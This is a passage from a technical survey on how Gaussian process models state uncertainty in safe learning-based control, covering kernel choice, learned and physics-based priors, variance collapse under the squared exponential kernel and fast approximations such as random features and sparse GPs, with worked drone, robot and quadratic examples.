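A retreat must work where the system has strayed. In the framework of Fisac and colleagues, the safe controller comes from the same calculation as the safe set, so if the check shows that the disturbance interval is wrong, the controller that takes over may be wrong as well. In the fan flights this did no harm, because climbing took the vehicle out of the wind. But in the quadrotor simulations of Knuth and colleagues, the feedback meant to correct errors made them worse on paths that left the trusted domain, with an average maximum deviation of 10.6 against 4.3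 without feedback. GoSafe's backup controllers have better support, because earlier trials started from many of the states they have to handle. So do Goodall's, but only because their design uses a linear approximation of the true dynamics, which an engineer with a truly unknown system would not have. Some systems have no retreat at all, as when a doctor has already injected a dose and cannot withdraw it.

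Detection can also come too late. Suppose a drone descends at 2 m/s and its motors can slow it at 5 m/s² in still air. The model allows for a downward disturbance of up to 2 m/s², so the safe controller is designed around a deceleration of 3 m/s², which stops the drone in 0.67 m. In the last metre above the floor, an unexpected draught pushes down at 4 m/s². The motors can now slow the drone at only 1 m/s², and it needs 2 m to stop. Even if the check detects the draught the instant the drone enters it, the drone hits the floor at about 1.4 m/s. The check worked correctly, but it could not have detected the draught earlier because the readings from higher up contained no trace of it.

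The drone would have been safe if it had entered the last metre at less than 1.4 m/s. To choose that speed, the engineer needs an upper bound on the strength of disturbances in air the drone has not yet flown through, and she has to get that bound from something other than the flight data.

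## The view that the prior should carry what is known beyond the data

For the drone, that bound could come from an aerodynamic formula for flight near the ground, or from the records of a similar drone. On the fourth view, the engineer should build such knowledge into the GP. Beyond the data, the prediction depends on the prior anyway, and the usual prior implies that a measurement gives almost no information about the function three lengthscales away. Few engineers believe this about their machine, but they accept it as a default. Supporters of this fourth view think engineers can choose a better prior.

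### A physical model as the prior mean

The simplest device replaces the zero mean with a physical model $m(x)$ and leaves the GP to learn only the residual $g$:

$$f(x)=m(x)+g(x),\qquad g\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,k).$$

When the prior mean is a physics model, predictions far from the data revert to that model's instead of to zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this approach for a pendulum, and Fisac and colleagues used it for a quadrotor.

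The norm-based error bounds still hold with $\|f-m\|_k$ in place of $\|f\|_k$, so a good physical model lowers the norm limit that the engineer needs. For a given $\beta$, the model doesn't narrow the band, because $m$ does not appear in the formula for $\sigma$. Suppose the model predicts a value of 5 at some remote input, the safety threshold is 0 and the residual has a prior standard deviation of 1. An engineer who subtracts two standard deviations will certify that input without having measured anywhere near it, relying on her own estimate of how wrong the physics can be.

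### Structure in the kernel

A kernel can also restrict the shape of the function. The linear kernel $1+xx'$ produces only straight lines, and $(1+xx')^2$ produces only polynomials of degree two or less. A periodic kernel gives the function's values at two inputs a high correlation if the inputs are a whole number of periods apart, however distant they are. Adding kernels describes a function that is a sum of independent parts. Cho and colleagues combine a squared exponential kernel for local smoothing with a periodic kernel and a polynomial kernel, because predictions from the squared exponential kernel alone drift back to the mean near the edge of the data.

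Some kernels encode a physical law exactly. An undamped oscillator obeys $f''=-\omega^2 f$, and every function that the kernel $\cos(\omega(x-x'))$ produces satisfies this equation. Two exact readings then determine the motion for all time, unless they are a whole number of half-periods apart. Other laws help less with extrapolation. To model a force that conserves energy, an engineer can put a GP on the potential energy and differentiate it. Every predicted force field then conserves energy, but if the kernel decays with distance, the predicted force still returns to zero far from the data.

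A small example shows how much the predictions depend on the kernel. Suppose the true safety function is $f(x)=1+x^2/4$, and an input is safe if $f\ge 0$. The engineer takes 100 readings at each of −1, 0 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the three averages happen to equal the true values. She fits two zero-mean GPs, one with the squared exponential kernel of the running example and one with the kernel $(1+xx')^2$. The table gives each prediction plus or minus two standard deviations.

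| Input | True value | Squared exponential | Polynomial, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.10 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.87 ± 1.44 | 2.00 ± 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.02 ± 2.00 | 5.00 ± 0.38 |

At the input 4, the squared exponential band misses the true value by almost 3. The mistake is harmless here because it only makes the engineer refuse a safe input, but it shows that the default prior isn't neutral. The norm-based theorems would not have helped, because they require a finite norm and no polynomial except zero has one under the squared exponential kernel. This function has a norm of 1.03 under the polynomial kernel. The polynomial band widens away from the data, because a small error in the estimated curvature grows with $x^2$, but it stays narrow enough to certify the input 4 easily.

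### Eight kernels on two simulated systems

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a control problem in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026). Their method assumes a known linear model of the system and learns the rest with a GP while the system runs. In their first simulation, a velocity $v$ changes at the rate $-2v+v^2+u$, where $u$ is the control input. The linear model contains everything except $v^2$, so the residual is exactly quadratic. The second simulation models three connected water tanks, where the flows depend on the square roots of water levels or of their differences. The table shows how many test points fell inside nominal 95% intervals.

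| Kernel | Quadratic residual | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (SE) | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| SE, one lengthscale per input | 34.0% | 97.6% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| SE + Matérn 3/2 | 34.0% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 95.6% |
| SE + periodic | 34.0% | 98.9% | 73.2% | 100.0% |
| SE + linear | 34.0% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 64.4% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
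| Matérn 5/2 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

The polynomial kernel had no measurable error on the quadratic residual, while the squared exponential kernel's typical error was about five times its average stated standard deviation. Adding a linear or periodic part to the squared exponential kernel made no difference. All five kernels with a squared exponential part reached the same likelihood, the score that the fitting procedure maximises, so the procedure probably gave the extra parts almost no weight. The likelihood would also have been a poor guide to safety, because it was higher for the squared exponential kernel than for Matérn 5/2, which had larger errors but more than twice the coverage.

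The experimenters knew that the residual was quadratic and included the polynomial kernel as a reference, which is why it scored perfectly. That structure is wrong for the tanks, where the kernel had by far the largest error of the eight on Tank 1 (2.95, against at most 0.65 for the others) and covered too few points on Tanks 2 and 3. The rough Matérn 3/2 kernel, which did worst on the quadratic residual, covered nearly all the points. These figures pool all test points, so they don't isolate extrapolation, but they show that the right structure for one system can be a bad choice for another.

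Tonini and colleagues report that their controller violated no constraint in either simulation. This is weak evidence that the bands are accurate, because the quadratic system stayed safe even during the first three of its twelve rounds, when the bands covered only 37% of the test points.

### Priors learned from related tasks

An engineer who can't write down the right structure may have data from similar machines, or from the same machine under other conditions. Meta-learning fits the prior to such data. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* (Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, 2021), neural networks supply the prior's mean and kernel, and are trained until the prior fits the earlier tasks well.

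A prior learned from earlier tasks can become confident at inputs where none of those tasks had data. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues found gross overconfidence of this kind in existing methods. Their method, F-PACOH, draws random inputs from the whole domain during training and penalises the learned prior for differing at those inputs from an ordinary zero-mean GP with a wide band. The fit to the data can outweigh the penalty where the earlier tasks have data, but elsewhere the penalty dominates and keeps the prior close to the ordinary GP. F-PACOH therefore adds knowledge only where related tasks have data, which is sensible, but it leaves the engineer with the default prior everywhere else. It also needs enough random inputs to cover the domain, so its designers do not expect it to work well above about 50 dimensions.

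Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, adapted F-PACOH to safety. They first use the earlier data to choose the lengthscale and variance of that ordinary GP, looking for the values that give the narrowest confidence intervals that still contain all the test data. F-PACOH then learns the full prior, which is used in SafeOpt or a more goal-directed relative, GoOSE. One test case was a simulated high-precision positioning robot with three controller settings to tune. Each task was a movement of a different size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. The priors were learned from 20 earlier tasks with 400 readings each.

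On this robot and two artificial problems, the learned priors led to good settings much faster than ordinary priors did, and no run violated a safety limit. Each problem had at least four new tasks with five runs each, too few to establish a low failure probability. The new tasks also came from the same family as the old ones, as the method assumes. Its designers warn that it may fail to ensure safety if the new task differs systematically from the earlier ones or if there is too little earlier data.

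### A gap that a fading kernel cannot cross

Related data can also certify regions that an ordinary GP will never reach. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, prove a limit for kernels whose correlation fades with distance. Take $N$ readings, scaled so that their squares add up to at most $N$, with noise variance $\tau^2$, and an input $x$ so remote that its covariance with every reading is at most a small number $\delta$. If the prior mean is zero and the largest prior variance is $s^2$, the model's probability that $x$ meets the safety threshold $h$ satisfies

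$$\mathbb P\big(f(x)\ge h\mid\text{data}\big)\ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{N\delta/\tau^2-h}{\sqrt{s^2-N\delta^2/\tau^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As $x$ moves away, $\delta$ goes to zero and the right-hand side approaches $\Phi(-h/s)$, the probability under the prior, which is 50% in the running example.

Li and colleagues work through an example with ten readings, a noise variance of 0.01, a threshold of 0 and a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a fitted lengthscale of 0.126. No input more than 0.56 from every reading can pass a test at two standard deviations. The function has a second safe region more than 0.7 away, so the procedure never finds it. Collecting more data in the first region helps very little. For a squared exponential kernel with the same noise and threshold, the formula gives a limit of 3.5 lengthscales for 10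 readings and 4.7 for 1,000.

One way out is a kernel that does not fade, such as the cosine kernel of the oscillator.

Li and colleagues keep the fading kernel and add a source task, a related system on which the engineer already has plenty of data. They model the new system as the source function plus a difference, each with its own GP. Source readings in the second region then count as evidence about the new system there, so the procedure can reach that region despite the gap. The source function serves the same purpose as the physical prior mean, but it is learned from data instead of given by a formula. On two-dimensional random functions, their main method explored 2.8 separate safe regions on average, against 1.3 for an ordinary GP and 1.1 for a prior meta-learned by the 2022 method. Li and colleagues suspect that meta-learning did badly because it had only one source task. They kept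 only test problems in which every safe region of the new system had a safe counterpart in the source, so the results show how well transfer works when the source is a good guide to the new system.

### How closely related are the tasks?

The guarantee now depends on the correlation between the two systems, which the engineer usually estimates from the same few readings. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* that this estimate can be badly wrong. They gave the standard model two source tasks whose true correlation with the target was 0.8, with five readings on the target and four on each source. In one typical run, the model estimated the correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. Wrong signs were common over 25 repetitions.

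Better software will not fully solve this, because the readings contain too little information. Even if both tasks share all $N$ measured inputs, the variance of the estimated correlation $\hat\rho$ is at least

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)^2}{N(1+\rho^2)} .$$

For a true correlation of 0.5 and five shared inputs, that means a standard deviation of at least 0.3. Hvarfner and colleagues recommend ruling out negative correlations, fitting each task's offset and scale jointly with the rest of the model, and measuring both tasks at some of the same inputs. On simple problems, these changes made the model perform only as well as a GP that ignores the source. Their experiments concern ordinary optimisation, where a wrong correlation only wastes trials. In a safety test, a model with an estimated correlation of +1.00 would treat readings from the source as if the engineer had taken them on the target, and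 inputs would be certified as safe on that basis.

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, widen the band to allow for this uncertainty. They treat a simulator as the second task, compute a posterior distribution over the correlations, and choose a scaling factor that is valid for a set of correlations holding, for example, 95% of the posterior probability. The factor contains the term $2\|\mathbf y\|/\tau$, multiplied by a number that is at least 1, where $\|\mathbf y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. With 25 readings of size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the term comes to at least 100. A band of 100 standard deviations can certify an input only where the GP's posterior standard deviation is already very small. In their simulations, a good simulator still sped up safe optimisation considerably. But the guarantee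 assumes that the real system and the simulator are joint draws from the multi-task prior, so it covers uncertainty about how strongly the two are related but not about the form of the relation.

### Narrow bands that nothing checks

Critics of this view object that a confident prior makes the band narrow exactly where no reading can contradict it. The quadratic example shows the danger. Suppose the true function is

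$$f(x)=1+\frac{x^2}{4}-0.1\,(x^3-x).$$

The added term is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so the readings can be the same as before. Between those inputs it never exceeds 0.04, which is less than half the noise standard deviation, but at $x=4$ it lowers the function from 5 to −1. The polynomial kernel still predicts 5.00 ± 0.38 there, an error of more than 30 standard deviations, and the unsafe input is certified. With the squared exponential kernel, the band runs from −1.98 to 2.02, which includes the true value, and the input is not certified.

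Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, provide evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived functions. They search for the smallest change to the analyst's kernel that would reverse a decision, then ask whether the analyst could have had any reason to prefer one kernel to the other. They treat two kernels as interchangeable if random functions drawn from them look alike, or if the kernels differ no more than the original kernel varies when it is refitted to resampled data.

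In an artificial data set with 24 points, they looked for kernels that would shift the prediction by just 0.01. At an input outside the data, a kernel whose random functions looked the same as the original's was enough, while an input among the data required a clearly different kernel. They also modelled a hospital patient's heart rate and asked whether the upper end of the forecast 1.5 hours ahead would reach 130 beats per minute, a common alarm threshold. It stayed below the threshold with the original kernel but rose above it with an interchangeable one. For a second patient, whose heart rate was falling when the record ended, the search found no interchangeable kernel that changed the answer. This does not prove that the answer is robust, because such a search can only show that a decision is fragile.

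The third example from Stephenson and colleagues is a well-known textbook model of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Its highly structured kernel is the sum of four kernels, including one for the yearly cycle. When the model was fitted to data up to 2003, its mean prediction was more than three standard deviations below 415 parts per million, the level the atmosphere reached in 2019. The periodic part matched the seasons well but didn't help predict the long-term rise. A slightly distorted version of the kernel, which they judged to express the same prior beliefs, did reach 415. Because they found this version by aiming for that number, it shows how loosely the data and the stated beliefs constrained the forecast, but doesn't provide a method for making a better one.

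Supporters of structured priors can answer that the engineer should include her doubts in the model too. In the quadratic example, she can add a squared exponential kernel to the polynomial one to allow for a smooth deviation from the quadratic. If the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction at $x=4$ becomes 5.0 ± 1.9. She would still certify the input, wrongly if the cubic term is present. If the deviation has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction becomes 6.2 ± 15.2, because she can no longer tell a true curvature from a local bump using readings between −1 and 1. That band contains both the quadratic's 5 and the cubic's −1, so she could not certify the input. Both standard deviations fit the readings well, so she has to choose between them using what she knows about the machine.

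## Does the stated uncertainty grow away from the data?

In the last example, the engineer did not certify an unsafe input because the squared exponential kernel gave a wide band at $x=4$. For any GP whose kernel fades with distance, $\sigma(x)$ returns to the prior standard deviation far enough from a fixed set of measurements. The distance required depends on the kernel and on the number of measurements, and Karvonen and Oates prove that it can be very large with the squared exponential kernel. The stated uncertainty may therefore grow much more slowly away from the measurements than many users expect.

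### How the variance collapses

Take one input variable, exact readings and a prior variance of 1. If the engineer takes $n$ readings anywhere in the interval from $a$ to $b$, the largest posterior variance in the whole interval is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(b-a)}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!} .$$

For an interval of width 4 and a lengthscale of 2, this limit is $2\cdot 8^n/n!$. Below 20 readings it exceeds 1, which is uninformative because the variance can never be larger than 1. At 20 readings it is 0.95, at 25 it is 0.005, and at 30 it is 0.00001. The theorem holds wherever the readings lie, so even if all 30 were within 0.01 units of one end, the stated standard deviation at the other end would be at most 0.003.

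The proof compares the GP with a cruder method. With exact readings, the posterior variance at $x$ equals the smallest worst-case squared error that any weighted sum of the readings can achieve there, over all functions of norm at most 1. Any particular choice of weights therefore gives an upper limit on the variance. Karvonen and Oates choose the weights that draw a polynomial of degree $n-1$ through the readings. Its error is at most $(b-a)^n/n!$ times the largest $n$th derivative of the function, and for a function of norm 1 that derivative is at most

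$$\ell^{-n}\sqrt{\frac{(2n)!}{2^n\,n!}} .$$

This grows much more slowly than $n!$, so the error goes to zero. Nothing in the argument requires a reading near $x$.

The running example, with lengthscale 1, shows how quickly the collapse sets in. Using a series expansion of the kernel, one can write a draw from the prior as

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2/2}\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\xi_p\,\frac{x^p}{\sqrt{p!}},$$

where the $\xi_p$ are independent standard normal numbers. One exact reading at zero reveals $\xi_0$. As $n$ exact readings move together around zero, they come to reveal the first $n$ of these numbers, and the variance that remains is

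$$\sigma^2(x)=e^{-x^2}\sum_{p\ge n}\frac{x^{2p}}{p!} .$$

With $n=1$ this is the familiar $1-e^{-x^2}$. At distance 3 it gives the following values.

| Exact readings packed around zero | Stated standard deviation at distance 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.003 |

According to the formula, 25 readings from almost the same place are enough to determine the function at distance 3 almost completely. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2, the standard deviation there would stay above 0.99 no matter how many readings the engineer took close to zero.

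### Why local readings fix the whole function

Every function in the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel is analytic, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. For this kernel the series even converges everywhere, so the derivatives at one point determine the whole function. Two analytic functions that agree on any open patch, however small, agree everywhere. (This is why the irreducible uncertainty in the earlier table was zero for this kernel.)

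Few machines behave like the analytic functions that the prior assumes. The robot arm from an earlier section measures no contact force while it moves freely, then hits a table. An analytic function that is zero along a stretch is zero everywhere, so the prior gives this force profile zero probability. After 25 exact, closely spaced readings of zero force, the GP predicts a force of $0\pm0.006$ three lengthscales beyond them, whether or not a table is there.

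Karvonen and Oates also computed the variance for a model with two input variables over the square $[-2,2]^2$, with a lengthscale of 2 and exact readings on a grid in the corner $[1,2]^2$. With Matérn kernels of smoothness 1/2 and 3/2, the variance rose quickly outside the corner. With the squared exponential kernel, it was practically zero throughout $[0,1]^2$, where there were no readings, and much smaller than the Matérn variances in the rest of the square. Adding readings in the corner lowered this variance everywhere.

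In $d$ dimensions, their upper limit on the variance for a grid with $m$ values per coordinate is $2d\,(\sqrt2(b-a)/\ell)^{2m}/m!$. For this square, the limit reaches 0.01 with a 25 by 25 grid. With six inputs, 25 values per coordinate would take 244 million readings, so the formula is less worrying for a system such as a drone than for one with a single input. However, the true variance may shrink to near zero with far fewer readings than the limit suggests.

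There is an exception with two or more inputs. If every reading lies on the zero set of some polynomial, such as a line or a circle in the plane, the variance at any point off that set stays above a positive constant however many readings are taken. The polynomial multiplied by $e^{-\|x\|^2/2\ell^2}$ belongs to the RKHS and is zero at every reading but not off the set, so the readings cannot rule it out. This case arises in practice when a machine runs under a fixed linear feedback law, in which the control is always the same linear function of the state. All the recorded points then lie on a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. One lengthscale off that plane, the standard deviation is at least 0.80 even if the engineer knows the function perfectly on the plane.

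### Why fitting the lengthscale does not help

Shortening the fitted lengthscale slows the collapse equally everywhere, so it does not restore the missing uncertainty away from the data. Karvonen and Oates give a rule for shrinking $\ell$ as data accumulate that makes their limit on the variance fall like $n^{-2s}$, the rate expected of a Matérn kernel of smoothness $s$. With the shrinking squared exponential kernel, this limit holds over the whole domain, including parts with no readings, whereas the Matérn variance falls at that rate only where readings become dense. Fitting an overall variance does not solve the problem either.

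The fitted value can also be wrong in a way that makes the stated uncertainty too small. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, studied a prior very close to the squared exponential one, in an idealised model where the engineer observes the whole function under noise. They showed, as mentioned in the first section, that credible sets can miss the truth with probability approaching one. This happens for functions whose Fourier coefficients shrink at a steady power rate, as they do for functions of limited smoothness, because the usual fitting procedure chooses a prior that is too smooth. Widening the credible set by any constant factor doesn't help, but a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size does. For analytic functions a constant factor is enough, which fits Karvonen and Oates's diagnosis well. Because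 the idealised model leaves no part of the domain unobserved, the result also shows that the problem isn't limited to extrapolation.

### What noise changes

The variance still collapses when the readings are noisy, but Karvonen and Oates can no longer say how fast. If the inputs densely fill some patch, the variance goes to zero on every bounded region as the number of readings grows. They call the kernel "far less dangerous" with noise than without it.

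A calculation for the running example suggests that this is, if anything, an understatement. With noise variance $\tau^2$, the posterior variance satisfies

$$\sigma^2(x)\ \ge\ \frac{g(x)^2}{\|g\|_k^2+\sum_i g(x_i)^2/\tau^2}$$

for every non-zero function $g$ in the RKHS. A function that is tiny at the readings but large at $x$ therefore keeps the variance at $x$ high, because noise would hide it. Let all readings lie within half a lengthscale of zero, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. For a suitable $g$, the formula shows that the standard deviation at distance 3 is still at least 0.9 after 10,000 readings, and at least 0.6 after a billion.

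Noise does less to keep the standard deviation large at inputs closer to the data. With 100 readings at each of the inputs −1, −0.5 and 0 and the same noise, the standard deviation at $x=1$ is 0.57. Under the Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2, it could not fall below 0.82, whatever readings the engineer took at inputs of zero or below.

The exact case matters mostly for simulators, which return the same answer each time. In this case, when the variance is tiny, the kernel matrix is also one that a computer can barely invert. With a lengthscale of 2, eight evenly spaced readings on the unit interval are enough to exhaust double precision. Software packages therefore add a small artificial noise variance, called a nugget, which defaults to $10^{-8}$ in GPy and $10^{-6}$ in GPyTorch. By the inequality above, a nugget of $10^{-8}$ would keep the standard deviation in the table's last row above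 0.7, compared with 0.003 without it. Karvonen and Oates object to changing a model just to make the arithmetic work, and such a change is an odd basis for a safety margin.

### Kernels that keep their uncertainty

For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove that the common belief is right. Let $\delta$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest reading. For smoothness $\nu$ and $\delta\le1$,

$$\sigma^2(x)\ \ge\ C\,\delta^{2\nu},$$

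where the constant $C$ depends on the kernel but not on the noise, the number of readings or where they lie. The proof uses a smooth bump centred at $x$ that is zero beyond distance $\delta$. The bump is zero at every reading, so the data cannot exclude it, and it has a finite norm under a Matérn kernel. Under the squared exponential kernel it has none, because no analytic function is zero outside a small ball and non-zero inside it.

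With one input and smoothness 1/2, the tightest possible lower bound on the variance is $\tanh(\delta/\ell)$, where $\delta$ is the distance to the nearest reading and $\ell$ is the lengthscale. Half a lengthscale from the nearest reading, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.68, even with readings on both sides.

This distinction is older than the 2026 paper. In *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, Vazquez and Bect (2009) say that a GP has the no-empty-ball property if the variance at $x$ can go to zero only when readings come arbitrarily close to $x$. They proved that Matérn kernels have the property and that the squared exponential kernel does not. The property holds if the kernel's spectral density, its weight on each frequency, falls no faster than some power of the frequency. Karvonen and Oates show that it fails if the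 density falls exponentially or faster. Kernels whose functions are infinitely differentiable but not analytic lie between these two cases. Their variance also stays positive away from the readings, though with a much weaker lower bound, so infinite smoothness alone doesn't cause the variance to collapse.

Lower limits on a GP's posterior variance are less common than one might expect, given how much safety arguments rely on them. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, for example, give an upper limit like the one in their 2021 paper. An engineer needs an upper limit to show that learning works, but she needs a lower limit to show that the GP's stated uncertainty will be high where she has no data.

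Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2 or 5/2 as the default. A model with this kernel can still be overconfident, because its uncertainty never exceeds the prior standard deviation and rises to that level too slowly away from the data if the lengthscale is too long. But they note that fitting the kernel settings often corrects this in a Matérn model, though it cannot in a squared exponential one.

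### What the collapse means for the error bounds

None of this contradicts the uniform error bounds, because the inequality $|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)$ holds even when $\sigma(x)$ is tiny. In the table's last row, $\sigma$ is 0.0029 at distance 3, so any function that is zero at the 25 readings and 1 at that point has a norm of at least 340. A norm limit of 2 excludes such functions, and under that limit the narrow band is correct. The robot arm's contact force has no finite norm, so no value of $B$ would have been valid for it, and the engineer is wrong to assume that it belongs to the space.

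A Bayesian guarantee depends on the kernel in the same way. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, writes down the true mean squared error of a prediction made with the wrong kernel. If the GP predicts $\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\mathbf y$ and the function really comes from a prior with kernel $k_*$, the error is

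$$k_*(x,x)+\boldsymbol\lambda^\top\Sigma_*\boldsymbol\lambda-2\,\mathbf k_*(x)^\top\boldsymbol\lambda ,$$

where $\Sigma_*$ is the true covariance matrix of the readings. Take exact readings at −0.1 and 0, and let the function be a draw from the Matérn prior of smoothness 1/2 with lengthscale 1. A squared exponential GP with the same lengthscale weights the two readings by −5.8 and 6.3 to predict the value at $x=1$, because it extrapolates the slope between them. It states a standard deviation of 0.55. By Rivera's formula the typical error is 2.7, five times as large. The jagged function has no slope to extrapolate, and a GP with the right kernel would have used only the reading at 0 and stated 0.93.

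### Approximations that lose variance

Even with a good kernel, the software may not compute the variance that the formulas define. Exact GP calculations take time proportional to $n^3$, so with many readings engineers use approximations. A popular one replaces the kernel with a finite list of $M$ features,

$$k(x,x')\approx\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'),$$

where the features are usually sines and cosines. In the method of random Fourier features, the computer draws their frequencies at random from the kernel's spectral density. The GP then becomes a linear regression with $M$ unknown weights.

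If a model is a weighted sum of sines and cosines with $M$ weights, then $M$ exact readings at suitable inputs fix all the weights, and the stated variance is zero everywhere, even far from the data. Choosing a Matérn kernel no longer prevents this, because any finite sum of sines and cosines is analytic. With noisy readings the variance falls more gradually, but it still goes to zero everywhere as the readings fill even a small patch.

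*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) defines variance starvation as systematic underestimation of uncertainty away from the data. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a model that has 500 random features. Fitting the data uses up the model's degrees of freedom, so it extrapolates arbitrarily and with too little uncertainty. Predictions away from the data can deteriorate even when features outnumber readings, as they visibly did in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) with 2,000 features and 1,000 readings. The paper explains that Fourier features represent the prior efficiently because its statistical properties are the same everywhere, but represent the posterior badly because its properties vary.

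Choosing the frequencies more cleverly doesn't always help. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) compares several approximations with a full GP on 5,000 readings, using the same kernel settings for all of them. Random features severely underestimated the uncertainty. One set of features from a numerical integration rule had variance starvation where data were sparse, and another did slightly better.

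Sparse GPs, the other common approximation, summarise the data through a small number of inducing points. Their behaviour far from the data depends on the version. The simplest version writes the function as a weighted sum of kernels centred at the inducing points. If the kernel fades with distance, so does every term of the sum, and the model predicts zero with almost no uncertainty far from those points. Other versions add back the variance that the inducing points do not explain, so they return to the prior as a full GP does.

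Tonini and colleagues tested a version of the second kind, called FITC, in the two simulations described earlier. For the quadratic residual, the full GP's nominal 95% intervals covered 90% of the test points. FITC's coverage was also 90% with 10 inducing points, but it was 5%, 15% and 10% with 20, 30 and 40. Variance starvation is probably not the main reason for the low coverage, because the predictions were also far worse than the full GP's, with typical errors four to eight times as large. Adding inducing points should not make predictions worse, so the fitting procedure may have failed. On the water tanks, FITC with 20 or more inducing points gave about 94% coverage overall, against 100% for the full GP, but only about 83% on Tank 2. Answers took 0.03 seconds instead of 66. Tonini and colleagues advise engineers to recalibrate the variance or raise $\beta$ before using a sparse GP in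 a safety test.

### Learned features that bring distant inputs together

Deep kernel learning passes each input through a neural network $\psi$ before applying an ordinary kernel, so that $k(x,x')=k_0(\psi(x),\psi(x'))$. This suits inputs such as images, where distance between raw inputs means little. The uncertainty now grows with distance from the features of the training data, but the network may map an input unlike any in the training data to almost the same features as a familiar one. The GP then reports high confidence for that input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse and argues that the training objective encourages it.

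The fitting objective from the first section shows why. If the engineer also fits an overall scale for all the variances, the objective's first term equals the number of readings at the optimum, whatever the network does. Training can then improve the score only by lowering the determinant in the second term. It does this by moving the features of different inputs together, which makes the rows of the kernel matrix more alike. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that training on many different tasks did not reliably prevent this collapse. The paper avoided it by changing the training, for instance by restricting the lengthscales to a narrow range.

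A more direct remedy is to constrain the network. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) follows earlier work in limiting the Lipschitz constant of a network with residual connections, in which each layer adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L<1$, then

$$\|(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\|\ \ge\ (1-L)\,\|x-x'\| ,$$

so different inputs cannot end up with identical features. The guarantee can be weak, however. With four layers and $L=0.9$, distances may shrink by a factor of 10,000, which could bring an input ten lengthscales away to within a thousandth of a lengthscale. Karvonen and Oates add that the ordinary kernel in these models is often the squared exponential one. Combined with a network built from analytic functions, it gives an analytic kernel again, so they suggest avoiding such networks.

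Some safety methods already use deep kernels. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) combines one with regression error bounds to decide which actions a system may take. The norm assumption behind such bounds is harder to justify for a learned kernel. If the network maps two states to the same features, every function in the RKHS has the same value at both, so the space excludes the dynamics of any system that behaves differently in them. The standard theorems also require the engineer to fix the kernel before seeing the data used in the bound.

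### A bound that includes the approximation

Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) present a fast GP method with a uniform error bound in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, and know of no earlier one. They place the frequencies on a regular grid, give each a weight that falls off like the squared exponential kernel's spectral density, and keep only those with the largest weights. Because the grid is fixed, they can calculate what the discarded frequencies might have contributed.

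Let $g$ be the unknown function and $Pg$ the part of it that the retained features can represent. If $g$ has norm at most $B$ in the space of the full, untruncated grid, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all numbers of readings $N$,

$$|g(z)-\mu_N(z)|\ \le\ |g(z)-Pg(z)|+\beta_N\,\sigma_N(z) .$$

The first term on the right is at most $2B$ times the square root of the total discarded weight, and the paper gives a computable limit on that weight. The factor $\beta_N$ is the one from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis plus a correction, because the discarded part of $g$ also distorts the readings. If the first term is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the correction is at most $\sqrt N\,\epsilon/\tau$. This bound grows with the number of readings, so the engineer has to keep enough frequencies to make it small.

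In their test on a simulated pendulum, she can do so easily. With 400 readings and the test's settings, the correction is at most 0.2, while $B$ alone contributes 20 to $\beta_N$. Over 50 runs, the fast GP explored about as well as a full one, and its computing time hardly depended on the amount of data. The test was easy because the physical model's only errors were a linear approximation and a pendulum mass set less than 1% too low.

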